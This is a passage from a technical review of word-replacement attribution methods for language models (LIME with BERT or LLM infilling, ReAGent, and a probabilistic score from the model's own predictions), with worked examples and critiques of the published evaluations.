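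With BERT, LIME also reached only about the same performance as leave-one-out deletion, which runs the classifier just once per word. LIME with BERT beat leave-one-out deletion in three of the same six tests and lost in the other three.

Agreement with people's highlights on SST fell slightly, from an F1 of 0.5677 for plain LIME to 0.5573 with BERT and 0.5566 with fine-tuned BERT, but these differences are too small to mean much. All three versions scored higher than single-word deletion (0.534) and IM (0.519), so hiding many words at once seems to have mattered more for this measure than how the gaps were filled.

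### What one guess leaves out

IM averages over many candidates, but LIME with BERT uses one. In the constructed example of "The film was ___", the likeliest word was "great", with a probability of 0.5. If BERT always inserts it, every word is compared with "great":

| Original word | Score against the average | Score against the top guess |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.315 | 0 |
| long | −0.135 | −0.45 |
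| bad | −0.585 | −0.90 |

The first row shows the more serious problem. When the top guess is the original word, the text does not change, but LIME's linear model still records the word as missing and so learns that removing "great" has no effect. IM only shrinks the scores of guessable words, but using a single guess cancels the effect completely even when the original word has a probability of only one half.

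Pham and colleagues give two reasons for using only the top guess: averaging over every combination would take far too long, and the top guess already has most of the probability, at least 0.81. The first reason is sound, since ten gaps with ten candidates each give ten billion ways to complete one sample. But the 0.81 figure comes only from texts with a single gap where BERT predicted the original word. With half the words missing, BERT has much less context, and its top guess may have a low probability.

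The top guesses for each gap may also not fit together. Suppose BERT is completing "The film is set in ___ ___" and considers four cities, with these invented probabilities: New York 0.30, Los Angeles 0.25, San Diego 0.25 and San Francisco 0.20. The most likely first word is "San", with 0.45 in total, and the most likely second word is "York", with 0.30, so filling the gaps independently produces "San York". Filling them in turn, as IM's formula for pairs does, produces "San Diego", which is a real city but less likely than New York.

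Pham and colleagues got similar results whether they filled the gaps all at once or one at a time. Mismatched words may therefore matter less than expected, although both versions use only the top guess for each gap.

Filling each gap with a word drawn at random according to BERT's probabilities, as OLM does, would avoid most of these losses without extra runs of the classifier. "Great" would then come back in half the samples instead of all of them. A single draw makes each sample noisier, but LIME's linear model already averages over 1,000 samples. To keep neighbouring words consistent, BERT would have to fill the gaps one at a time, running once per gap instead of once per sample.

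### Credit for words that BERT wrote

When many words are removed at once, the words still visible affect how BERT fills the gaps, so they can receive credit or blame for BERT's predictions. Marginalizing a single word doesn't have this problem.

The constructed job-reference classifier outputs 0.80 for "he" and 0.40 for "she", whatever the occupation. Suppose a long reference includes the sentence "The nurse said she was ready to lead", and BERT fills a missing pronoun with "she" when "nurse" is visible and with "he" when "nurse" is also missing. The output is then 0.80 when both words are missing and 0.40 in every other sample.

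This case has the same form as the example with "great" and "superb", so "she" and "nurse" each score about −0.2, although the classifier never uses the occupation. IM would give "nurse" exactly zero, and so would plain LIME, apart from sampling noise.

Averaging over BERT's candidates reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If "she" has a probability of 0.95 beside "nurse" and 0.50 without it, "nurse" still scores about −0.09. Observational Shapley values had the same kind of error with body mass index.

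### Replacements written for a label

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila et al., January 2026) replaces BERT with a large language model (LLM), Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each sample, the method chooses which words to remove, and the LLM must fill the gaps with fluent text while keeping the other words unchanged. The classifier then labels the result, and a linear model turns the outputs into scores, as in LIME.

The method uses only 20 samples per text. It prompts an LLM for ten neutral samples, whose replacement words should preserve the classifier's original label, and ten boundary samples, whose replacements should push the text towards a different label. For the boundary samples, the method first hides words already thought likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and instructs the LLM not to replace them with synonyms. Otherwise the LLM might change "terrible" to "poor" and leave the label unchanged.

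Aiming at a label is useful because LIME's samples contain only words from the original text and so may not represent all the classes, as Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLiMe*. If the classifier labels every sample favourable, the linear model has little to learn from. Banning synonyms also prevents the LLM from simply restoring a guessable word, the main weakness of using BERT for replacements.

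The drawback is that the samples no longer show which words would normally fill the gaps. Suppose a classifier gives a review 0.1 for "favourable" if it finds a negative word and 0.9 if it doesn't. "A brilliant film about chess" contains no negative word, so the output stays at 0.9 whichever word is deleted, and deletion gives every word a score of zero. In the ten boundary samples, the LLM replaces "brilliant" with words like "dreadful", and the output falls to 0.1. If "brilliant" stays in the neutral samples, where the output is 0.9, the linear model can give it a score of up to 0.8.

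IM would give "brilliant" a much lower score. If BERT assigns negative words a total probability of 0.1 in that gap, the average output is 0.82 and "brilliant" scores 0.08. BERT's predictions don't take the label into account, so negative words appear only as often as BERT predicts them in that context. LIME-LLM's score instead measures whether the changes that the LLM predicts will flip the label actually flip it. The score still depends on the classifier, since it would stay low if "dreadful" had no effect. But LIME-LLM selects "brilliant" for testing in advance and leaves out "chess".

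That choice matters more with so few samples. SST-2 sentences average about 20 tokens, so the linear model may have 21 coefficients to estimate from 20 outputs. The data alone cannot determine them, so the result depends partly on how the fit penalizes large coefficients. If two words are always removed together, the linear model cannot separate their effects.

LLiMe gives the LLM even more freedom. It uses the classifier's responses to generate new sentences with a wider vocabulary than the original's, and suggests edits that would change the prediction. Mihaila and colleagues object that a free paraphrase changes wording, grammar and tone together, so a linear model cannot separate their effects on the output. Keeping the visible words fixed partly avoids this problem, though the words the LLM inserts still affect the result.

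### The comparison on 150 texts

Mihaila and colleagues tested the methods on BERT classifiers with 50 texts each from SST-2, CoLA and HateXplain, which labels social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They measured how well each method ranked the words people marked as important. The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random scores get 0.5.

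| ROC-AUC (higher is better) | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| Partition SHAP, based on Shapley values | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three. Its lead over Integrated Gradients on SST-2 was only 0.016, measured on 50 sentences, and the paper gives confidence intervals only for LIME. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the top-ranked words, Integrated Gradients was ahead on SST-2 (0.483 against 0.425) and slightly ahead on HateXplain (0.491 against 0.485).

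LIME-LLM also makes far fewer calls to an LLM than LLiMe. It produces all 20 samples in one call and took 58 minutes for the 150 texts, while LLiMe made 3,550 calls and took 11 hours. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86 per cent of the HateXplain posts, probably because the LLM's safety filters blocked toxic paraphrases, so its score of 0.480 on that dataset is hard to interpret.

The results for ordinary LIME are suspicious. Mihaila and colleagues explain its result of 0.255 on CoLA by saying that broken samples provide no signal about grammar, but word scores with no signal would get about 0.5. LIME ranked the marked word below the unmarked one about three times in four, so its scores must contain a signal in the wrong direction. Reversing them all would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, better than LIME-LLM on both.

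One possible cause is how the classes are numbered. LIME's software explains class 1 unless the user asks for another. Hugging Face's *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)* lists class 1 as "acceptable" in the common version of CoLA, but Mihaila and colleagues tested only unacceptable sentences. With two classes, explaining the wrong one reverses every score. In HateXplain, Hugging Face lists class 1 as "normal", the one class Mihaila and colleagues left out. On SST-2 they used equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the default would reverse half of the explanations and bring the average close to 0.5, which is what they found.

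They don't report which class they explained, so this is a conjecture, but it fits all three results and the earlier finding by Pham and colleagues that LIME agreed with people's highlights on SST better than single-word deletion did. Until someone rules it out, the reported improvements of 34 to 135 per cent over LIME are not good evidence for fluent replacements.

Another discrepancy in the settings is the kernel width, which controls the weights. Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default as 0.75, but the documentation lists 25 for text, and 0.75 appears only in the formula for tables. If they used 0.75 for text, a sample missing one word in 20 would have a weight of 0.003, and samples missing more words would hardly count. LIME would then come close to leave-one-out deletion. This could change the scores but would not by itself reverse them.

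### How much the LLM contributes to the agreement

Agreement with people is a weak test of any explanation, especially when an LLM designs the samples, because LLMs are good at identifying the words people consider important, even without a classifier. While preparing the experiment, Mihaila and colleagues asked Claude to highlight the words that justified a label. Against small hand-labelled sets, its highlights reached an F1 of 0.66 on SST-2 and 0.88 on CoLA. An explanation method could therefore score well by reproducing the LLM's judgement, whatever the classifier does.

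This is harder to detect because Mihaila and colleagues kept only texts that the classifier labelled correctly. A classifier that mislabels "glorious failure" because of the word "failure" may process the text very differently from a person, and a faithful explanation would show that. Excluding such errors leaves fewer cases where a faithful explanation and a plausible one would differ.

Claude may also have influenced the answers the methods had to match. Claude's highlights helped to tune LIME-LLM's prompts for SST-2 and CoLA. The main text describes two people labelling the test sentences independently, but the appendix describes them as verifying highlights produced by an LLM. If the appendix is right, the answers may be biased towards the choices of Claude, which also wrote the replacements. HateXplain avoids this problem because people made its highlights.

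Mihaila and colleagues then varied the LLM and the weighting of the samples. Their standard weighting, called hybrid, averages two measures of a sample's similarity to the original text: how many words they share, and how close they are in meaning, as measured by another language model.

| LIME-LLM's ROC-AUC | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, hybrid weighting | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
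| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shared words only | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.622 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning only | 0.697 | 0.599 | 0.587 |
| GPT-4.1, hybrid weighting | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, hybrid weighting | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |

The hybrid weighting is best only on HateXplain, although the paper describes it as a consistent improvement. Weighting by shared words alone does better on CoLA, and weighting by meaning alone does better on SST-2. The differences are so small that 50 texts per dataset may be too few to rank the weightings reliably.

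Changing the LLM makes a larger difference. The HateXplain score is 0.550 with GPT-4.1 and 0.659 with Gemini, and LIME-LLM with GPT-4.1 scores below Integrated Gradients on both SST-2 and HateXplain. The classifiers were the same throughout, so these changes come from the LLMs' samples. Kim and colleagues saw the same dependence when they changed IM's infiller, but BERT, unlike the LLMs, was not given a target label.

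A more direct check would be to randomize the classifier's last layer, as Pham and colleagues did with IM, and measure LIME-LLM's agreement with people again. If the agreement stayed high, it would have to come from the LLM. Mihaila and colleagues do not report this test.

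## Replacing prompt words when the explained model generates text

A classifier gives one output for the whole text. A generative language model writes a passage one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An attribution can track the probability of one generated token or of a whole passage, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

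p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the t-th generated token. To score a prompt word's effect on a whole generated passage, one replaces the word and recomputes the probability of the original passage. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that letting the model write a new passage would measure something different.

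The formula also shows that each generated token becomes part of the input for the next one. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help the model predict "noir", but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". Someone who wants to know which prompt words led to "noir" should leave the French words in place and score only the prompt words.

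The choice of which tokens to score makes a large difference. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a model's answers to 120 questions. When all input tokens could receive credit, the model's own earlier words received 29 per cent, the question 25 per cent, and formatting tokens most of the rest. Scoring only the prompt changed nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens.

### How ReAGent works

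Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted word replacement to text generation. A generative model could supply the replacement probabilities itself, but ReAGent takes its replacement words from RoBERTa. To explain one generated token, the target, it goes through these steps:

1. Give every token before the target a random starting score.
2. Pick 30 per cent of these tokens at random.
3. Replace them with words that RoBERTa predicts.
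4. Run the explained model and measure Δp, the fall in the target's probability.
5. Add ln((1 + Δp)/(1 − Δp)) to the running score of each replaced token, and subtract the same amount from every other token's score.
6. Keep the highest-scored tokens and replace the rest with RoBERTa's words. Stop if the target is among the explained model's three most likely next tokens. Otherwise return to step 2.

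A softmax then turns the running scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In step 6, Zhao and Shan replace the lowest-scored 70 per cent of the tokens by default, while the version in Inseq, a toolkit for explaining text generation, keeps the top five. ReAGent repeats the procedure with three random seeds and averages the results. It needs only the explained model's output probabilities.

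One of the test prompts mentions a flight to Japan and ends "I was staying in the capital", and the target is "Tokyo". Suppose the probability of "Tokyo" is 0.6 and falls to 0.1 whenever "Japan" is among the replaced words. Δp is then 0.5, so the score of "Japan" rises by 1.10, but so does the score of every other word replaced in the same step. "Japan" scores higher than the others only after repeated steps, because some steps replace them but keep "Japan", and the probability then stays at 0.6.

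### Why the scores are not an average

ReAGent fills nearly a third of the text at once, with one word in each gap, whereas IM averages over many candidates for a single gap. ReAGent's printed formula also appears to draw each word uniformly from a set of RoBERTa's predictions, which would give more probable words no greater chance of being chosen.

ReAGent adds up the changes without dividing by the number of steps, so more steps would not bring its scores closer to IM's. In the Tokyo example, the running score of "Japan" rises by about 0.33 per step on average, and every other word's score falls by about 0.13. After ten average steps, the softmax would give "Japan" about 100 times the score of any other word, and after 100 steps nearly the entire total. The final scores therefore depend on when the procedure stops. They are also always positive, so a word that makes the target less likely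 gets a small positive score.

### Soft-NS and Soft-NC

Zhao and Shan evaluated ReAGent with two metrics that use every token's score instead of removing only the few highest-scoring tokens. Soft-NS (normalized soft sufficiency) keeps a random part of each token's embedding and sets the rest to zero. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80 per cent of its embedding. Soft-NC (normalized soft comprehensiveness) does the reverse, so the same token loses about 80 per cent.

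Both metrics compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after this change using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ_v (√p_v − √q_v)²)

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_remove / H₀

H₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, and H_keep and H_remove are the distances after the two partial changes. Higher is better for both metrics. Zhao and Shan report the logarithm of the ratio of each result to the result for random attributions, so zero means no better than random.

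They tested three GPT models and three OPT models, with between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. LongRA prompts contain a cue such as "Japan" and an irrelevant sentence, TellMeWhy asks why a character in a short story did something, and WikiBio asks for the continuation of a biography. These are the averages over the six models:

| Dataset | Soft-NC, ReAGent | Soft-NC, best of seven other methods | Soft-NS, ReAGent | Soft-NS, best of seven other methods |
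|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongRA | 5.402 | 1.865 | 1.136 | 0.451 |
| TellMeWhy | 4.504 | 2.161 | 1.024 | 0.045 |
| WikiBio | 1.982 | 1.906 | 1.087 | 0.765 |

ReAGent beat random attributions in all 36 combinations of model, dataset and metric, and came first in 23 of them. It came first in only one of the six combinations for GPT-J, the largest GPT model.

In another check on LongRA, using the smallest GPT model, ReAGent did about as well as averaged attention weights. The words that ReAGent ranked highest included the cue in 93.0 per cent of prompts and nothing from the irrelevant sentence in 71.0 per cent. The figures for attention weights were 93.6 and 70.7 per cent, yet attention weights were no better than random on either soft metric for the same model and dataset.

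The metrics may be flawed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows that Soft-NS favours methods that assign high scores to tokens overall, because higher scores keep more of the text. On long film reviews, random attributions kept 80 tokens on average and reached a raw Soft-NS of 0.132. Attention and four gradient-based methods kept 17 to 21 tokens and reached 0.05 to 0.09.

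ReAGent's scores add up to one, so unless Zhao and Shan rescaled them, Soft-NC removes the equivalent of one token. If the scores are spread evenly over a 36-token prompt, each token loses about 3 per cent of its embedding, which may hardly affect the output, whereas a token with the whole score loses all of its embedding. Running ReAGent for longer could therefore raise Soft-NC without changing how it ranks the words.

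### RoBERTa's words against random words

ReAGent uses RoBERTa because plausible replacements should give better attributions. Zhao and Shan tested this in an appendix by replacing words with random words from the vocabulary, and with random words of the same part of speech. Replacing a noun with a random noun, for example, preserves some grammar but ignores the meaning of the sentence.

| Model | Soft-NS, RoBERTa | Soft-NS, random | Soft-NS, same part of speech | Soft-NC, RoBERTa | Soft-NC, random | Soft-NC, same part of speech |
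|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 354M | 2.358 | 1.950 | 1.350 | 2.269 | 5.578 | 2.028 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 1.215 | 1.344 | 0.039 | 5.105 | 8.173 | 3.419 |
| GPT-J 6B | 1.593 | 0.943 | 1.758 | 2.739 | 6.908 | 3.217 |
| OPT 350M | 1.483 | 1.527 | 2.055 | 3.141 | 3.947 | 1.723 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.812 | 1.141 | 0.865 | 4.657 | 7.511 | 3.308 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.876 | 0.884 | 1.825 | 7.486 | 9.426 | 4.725 |

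RoBERTa's words scored highest in only one of the 12 comparisons, Soft-NS on the smallest GPT model. Random words had the highest Soft-NC on all six models, averaging 6.92 against 4.23 for RoBERTa's words. Average Soft-NS was similar for all three, at 1.39 for RoBERTa's words, 1.30 for random words and 1.32 for words of the same part of speech.

The results also didn't improve steadily as the replacements became more plausible. Words of the same part of speech fit better than random ones, but they had the lowest Soft-NC on five of the six models. Zhao and Shan say in a footnote that the two alternatives "empirically perform poorly", which these figures contradict. In the appendix, they say only that the alternatives don't bring consistently higher faithfulness.

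RoBERTa's clear advantage was in the number of steps before stopping:

| Average steps | RoBERTa | Random | Same part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 354M | 244 | 4,041 | 2,154 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 239 | 4,379 | 2,434 |
| GPT-J 6B | 364 | 3,126 | 2,105 |
| OPT 350M | 108 | 3,776 | 1,554 |
| OPT 1.3B | 265 | 4,291 | 2,642 |
| OPT 6.7B | 259 | 4,878 | 2,810 |

This saves a lot of computation, but it does not show that RoBERTa's words help identify the important tokens sooner, because the stopping rule also uses the replacement words. With random words, the explained model must predict "Tokyo" from a few original tokens surrounded by gibberish. With RoBERTa's words, the rest of the text is fluent, and RoBERTa may have restored some of the original words. This makes the rule much easier to meet, even if the tokens are ranked no better. For OPT 6.7B, runs with random words averaged 4,878 steps,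 close to the limit of 5,000, so many of them probably never met the rule.

The difference in steps also makes the faithfulness scores hard to compare. Random words had 9 to 35 times as many steps to build up large differences between tokens, which may explain their high Soft-NC. They also remove the original word more thoroughly, since RoBERTa can predict it from the context. A fairer test would compare the rankings after the same number of steps for each type of replacement.

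The scores also vary by chance. In Zhao and Shan's tests of different settings on the smallest GPT model, Soft-NC ranged from 1.481 to 4.009, and two rows with identical settings gave 1.481 and 2.170. The comparison of replacement words has no error bars, so small gaps such as 0.876 against 0.884 are meaningless, but the lead of random words on Soft-NC is too consistent to dismiss as noise. The experiment provides no good evidence that plausible words make ReAGent more faithful.

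### Later tests of ReAGent

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects the soft metrics by adjusting the scores until every method keeps the same expected amount of text, then averaging the results over different amounts. On the two main models, ReAGent's corrected Soft-NS was 0.459 and 0.419, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random attributions. Its corrected Soft-NC was no better than random overall, at 0.761 and 0.502 compared with 0.779 and 0.499.

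That is a poor result, but many of ReAGent's scores may have come from unfinished runs. To save time, the study limited it to 32 steps, whereas it had needed 108 to 364 on Zhao and Shan's models. Even with this limit, it took about 18 seconds per film review, compared with 0.3 seconds for attention weights.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, describe ReAGent as consistently second to their own method, but in their results for GPT-J on LongRA, its Soft-NC of 1.68 puts it fourth. In the same table, the GPT-J figures for five of the other methods match, to within rounding, the six-model averages that Zhao and Shan published earlier. Zhao and Shan list four of these five sets of figures under different methods. For example, the six figures for ContextCite are their averages for Gradient*Input. The 30 matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence,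 so ReAGent's rank in this table is not good evidence of how well it performs.

### Replacing whole sentences

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) used ReAGent to score whole sentences. RoBERTa was not suited to filling such large gaps, so they used Longformer, a masked language model for long texts.

The CAGE method also traces credit through sentences that the explained model wrote earlier. Suppose an answer depends 40 per cent on prompt sentence A and 60 per cent on a generated sentence, which itself depends entirely on prompt sentence B. Scoring only the direct effects of the prompt gives B no credit. CAGE passes the 60 per cent back to B. To do this, it sets negative scores to zero and rescales the scores behind each generated sentence so that they add up to one.

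Walker and Ewetz compared ReAGent with a simpler method that replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text. They ran a deletion test on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, using maths problems, questions that require several facts, and a task of repeating facts from the prompt. For the maths problems, they also measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose credit is within 50% of an equal share.

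| Maths problems | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test, ReAGent (lower is better) | 0.283 | 0.277 | 0.248 | 0.202 |
| Deletion test, end-of-sequence tokens | 0.289 | 0.285 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| Deletion test, ReAGent with CAGE | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.186 | 0.149 |
| Coverage, ReAGent (higher is better) | 0.252 | 0.309 | 0.196 | 0.250 |
| Coverage, end-of-sequence tokens | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
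| Coverage, ReAGent with CAGE | 0.437 | 0.472 | 0.458 | 0.436 |

CAGE improved ReAGent's results in every test. Without CAGE, ReAGent beat end-of-sequence tokens in 11 of 24 deletion comparisons across all three tasks and two ways of calculating the area. This count slightly understates ReAGent's performance, because the test removes sentences by inserting end-of-sequence tokens, which favours the method that does the same. Coverage involves no removal, and ReAGent led on that measure for all four models. However, only its lead of 0.047 on Llama 8B is clearly larger than chance variation would produce over 500 problems.

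A third method in the study also used end-of-sequence tokens, but measured the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of only the generated ones. Without CAGE, it beat ReAGent in all 24 deletion comparisons and led on coverage by 0.13 to 0.17. The deletion test favours this method too, but its lead on coverage suggests that which probabilities a method tracked mattered more than whether its replacement text was plausible.

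## Using the explained model's own word probabilities

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (May 2026) takes the replacement words from the explained model itself, whereas Zhao and Shan used RoBERTa as the infiller. In *Explainable AI for Science*, a set of lecture slides on the method, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) call it model-agnostic because it uses only the probabilities a model outputs.

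The score of a prompt token compares the response's probability given the full prompt with its probability averaged over the model's replacements for that token. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. With base-2 logarithms, a score of 1 means the response is twice as likely with the original token as it is on average with the replacements.

### Predicting a word from both sides

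A left-to-right model predicts each word from only the words before it, but filling a gap requires the words on both sides. Kuncoro, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders*, illustrate the problem with "The dogs by the window chase the cat". After "The dogs by the window", "bark" is a likely next word, but it does not fit before "the cat". They wanted to train BERT on two-sided predictions from a left-to-right model, and showed that Bayes' rule provides these predictions.

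Write a for the prompt before the gap, b for the prompt after it and w for a candidate word. The model gives the probability of w after a. It also gives the probability of b after a and w, as the product of the probabilities of the tokens in b. Multiplying the two gives the probability that w and then b follow a. Dividing by the total over all candidates v gives the probability of w when both sides are known:

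P(w | a, b) = P(w | a) · P(b | a, w) / Σ_v P(v | a) · P(b | a, v)

These are the weights for the average. If r is the response, its probability with the word unknown is

P(r | a, b) = Σ_w P(w | a, b) · P(r | a, w, b)

and the score of the original word w₀ is

score = log₂ [P(r | a, w₀, b) / P(r | a, b)]

The same model supplies every factor. Suppose the prompt is "The dogs by the window chase the cat", the response is "up a tree", and only two words can fill the gap. The numbers in this example are invented.

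| Word in the gap | Probability after "The dogs by the window" | Probability that "the cat" follows | Product | Weight | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chase | 0.2 | 0.0200 | 0.0040 | 0.909 | 0.05 |
| bark | 0.8 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.091 | 0.01 |

The average probability of the response is 0.909 × 0.05 + 0.091 × 0.01 = 0.046, so "chase" scores log₂(0.05/0.046), or about 0.11 bits. With weights based only on the preceding words, the average would be 0.018 and the score 1.47 bits. Most of the difference between the two scores comes from the two words after the gap.

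The paper's final formula for the score multiplies by P(w | a) twice in the average, which seems to be a mistake. The extra factor would raise the score of "chase" to 2.35 bits. The published results suggest that the code does not include it. In a prompt that begins "The police officer walked into the room", "police" scored close to zero. A model is unlikely to give "police", or any similar word, more than a 1 per cent chance after "The" alone, so the extra factor would have raised the score above 6 bits.

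### A run for every word in the vocabulary

A Transformer can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a known text in one run. Each candidate therefore takes one run over the prompt and the response, and a full sum for each prompt token takes one run per vocabulary entry. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, so a 50-token prompt requires about 6.4 million runs. IM's full sum, with BERT's smaller vocabulary, would need 1.5 million for a text of that length.

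Shilpika and colleagues computed the full sum on a supercomputer's graphics processors and suggest keeping only the most probable candidates in future. This worked well for IM, where BERT ranks the candidates in a single run using the words on both sides. Without much extra computation, a left-to-right model can rank them only by the preceding words, which put "bark" ahead of "chase" in the example. The first words of a prompt have little or no text before them, so a cut-off could discard the candidates that should get the most weight.

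Kuncoro and colleagues approximated the exact calculation by training another model to read from right to left, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each candidate, and dividing by that candidate's overall frequency. In a small language-modelling test, this was more than 50,000 times faster, and the average error in predicting the hidden word rose only from 2.50 to 2.68. For attribution, however, the right-to-left model would introduce a second model's predictions, which the method is meant to avoid.

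Words made of several tokens are even harder to average out. Doing this exactly for a two-token word would take 128,000², or about 16 billion, combinations. *Meet in the Middle* (2023) points out that even finding the single best filler takes time that grows exponentially with its length, because a left-to-right model cannot account for a bad join between the filler and the text after it. Some models learn to fill gaps directly from the text on both sides, but their gap-filling probabilities may not match their left-to-right probabilities.

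The computation that marginalizing requires helps explain why fixed tokens remain in use. *DeltaTrace* (2026), designed for models that write out their reasoning, replaces all the prompt tokens under study with end-of-sequence tokens at once. It scores the same response with and without the replacement, then divides the difference among the tokens in a backward pass through the network. This takes a handful of passes instead of millions, but the original prompt is compared with one full of end-of-sequence tokens.

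### Eight small models and seven prompts

The experiments use eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The models include GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two versions of Qwen. The seven prompts include short stories to continue, questions about a sentence, and the misleading question "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?" For each model and prompt, Shilpika and colleagues explained one response generated by always choosing the most likely next token, and one that was the most frequent of 500 random samples.

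They then replaced each prompt token with its most likely alternatives, enough to cover 90 per cent of the probability, and had the model write new responses. Replacing tokens with high scores changed the response most often. This is a useful check that the scores carry over from probabilities to the text the model writes. But the score itself measures how the original response's probability changes under these replacements, so the check is not independent evidence of faithfulness.

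The paper compares its score with five other methods on six of the models: LIME, two gradient-based methods, ReAGent, and occlusion, which masks or replaces one token at a time. The comparison uses comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a deletion test that replaces the top tokens, and infidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict the change in output when the prompt is randomly altered. The paper concludes that its score does better than the other methods "or within a close range" in most cases. Seven prompts are too few to rank methods with close results. There are no ReAGent results for Llama because the software could not run it on that model.

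The paper stresses that its score has no parameters to set, whereas ReAGent needs a replacement rate and a number of steps. This makes the result easier to reproduce and avoids ReAGent's dependence on when the procedure stops. But nobody compared the score with the same average computed from BERT's or RoBERTa's words, so the experiments give no evidence on whether using the explained model's own probabilities improves the attributions.

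### Contextual entropy

Besides the score, the method reports how uncertain the model is about each prompt token. This contextual entropy is the entropy of the weights:

S = −Σ_w P(w | a, b) · log₂ P(w | a, b)

The entropy is zero when one word has all the probability, and 17 bits when 128,000 words are equally likely. In the dog example it is 0.44 bits. Shilpika and colleagues also compute it with the response included in the context. This lowers it to 0.14 bits, because "up a tree" makes "chase" even more likely.

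The two sets of probabilities have a simple connection to the score, which follows from Bayes' rule:

score = log₂ [P(w₀ | a, b, r) / P(w₀ | a, b)]

The score measures how much the response raises the probability of the original word. In the example, the probability of "chase" rises from 0.909 to 0.980, and the log of that ratio is again 0.11 bits. A probability already close to one has little room to rise, which is another form of the limit on guessable words. Starting from 0.909, "chase" could never score more than 0.14 bits, even if the response were impossible without it.

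In most of the models, tokens with scores between −0.1 and 0.1 had low contextual entropy, while tokens with large positive or negative scores had high entropy. The limit made much of this pattern inevitable, and a score near zero doesn't show whether the response depended on a guessable token.

The entropy is most helpful for the exceptions. In the story about the police officer, the Llama model gave "customs" and "security" a higher probability than "police", so the context did not determine the word. Yet the score for "police" was near zero, and the response, about examining a doorknob more closely, hardly changed the probabilities of the candidates. The divergence between the two distributions, which is zero if they are identical, was only 0.0075. Here the low score does mean that the word mattered little, since a customs officer could examine the doorknob just as well. IM and OLM scores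 are ambiguous in the same way, so reporting the entropy beside them would also help.

The paper takes the alternatives "customs" and "security" as a sign of American usage in the training data. This is unconvincing because "police officer" is ordinary American English.

The paper draws a broader conclusion from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, where many tokens had high entropy and scores near zero. It calls such tokens noise and treats a large number of them as a sign of poor training. Weak predictions would raise the entropy, but some tokens should fit this description even for a perfectly trained model. In "My neighbour Anna asked what 2 + 2 is", nothing determines the name, and the answer should not depend on it. Comparing models on the same prompts partly corrects for this, though seven prompts are too few to judge a model's training.

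### "Passage" and "Sentence"

One prompt began with the label "Passage", followed by two sentences about the Cassini space probe and a question about its launch date. The Llama model answered "1997", but it first added the year to the question and then began describing the grammar of the sentence. The model's tokenizer splits "Passage" into "Pass" and "age", and "age" had a negative score. Among the alternatives, the model gave a higher probability to "entence", the end of "Sentence".

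When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label from "Passage" to "Sentence", the model's new response began with a stray quotation mark, followed by "The answer is 1997". They consider this response more coherent. Changing only the label's second token, to make "Passentence", produced the same response. They conclude that the format with "Passage" was probably rare in the training data and had confused the model.

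A negative score means that the original response would have been more likely with other words in the gap, not that the prompt is badly worded. The original response called the text "a simple declarative sentence", so a label containing "entence" fits it better. The score doesn't measure whether a new prompt would produce a better response. Here the new response was tidier, but it gave the same year and also discussed grammar ("The sentence is in the past tense"). A negative score can suggest a rewording worth trying, but someone still has to read the result.

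The score can miss large changes in the candidates for a position. At the final question mark of the same prompt, adding the response to the context changed the candidates drastically, with a divergence of 12.15. The response began with "1997?", so it strongly favoured "in", as in "launched in 1997?", and ruled out most other continuations. The question mark still scored near zero because the score depends only on the probability of the question mark itself, which hardly changed.

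Splitting words also makes scores hard to compare between models. "Question" was one token and scored high. "Passage" scored lower, and every model whose scores the paper discusses split it. GPT-Neo also split "Sentence" and gave it a lower score than models that kept the word whole. As with "condescending" in the discussion of OLM, hiding one piece of a word leaves the other piece as a clue.

### One distribution instead of two

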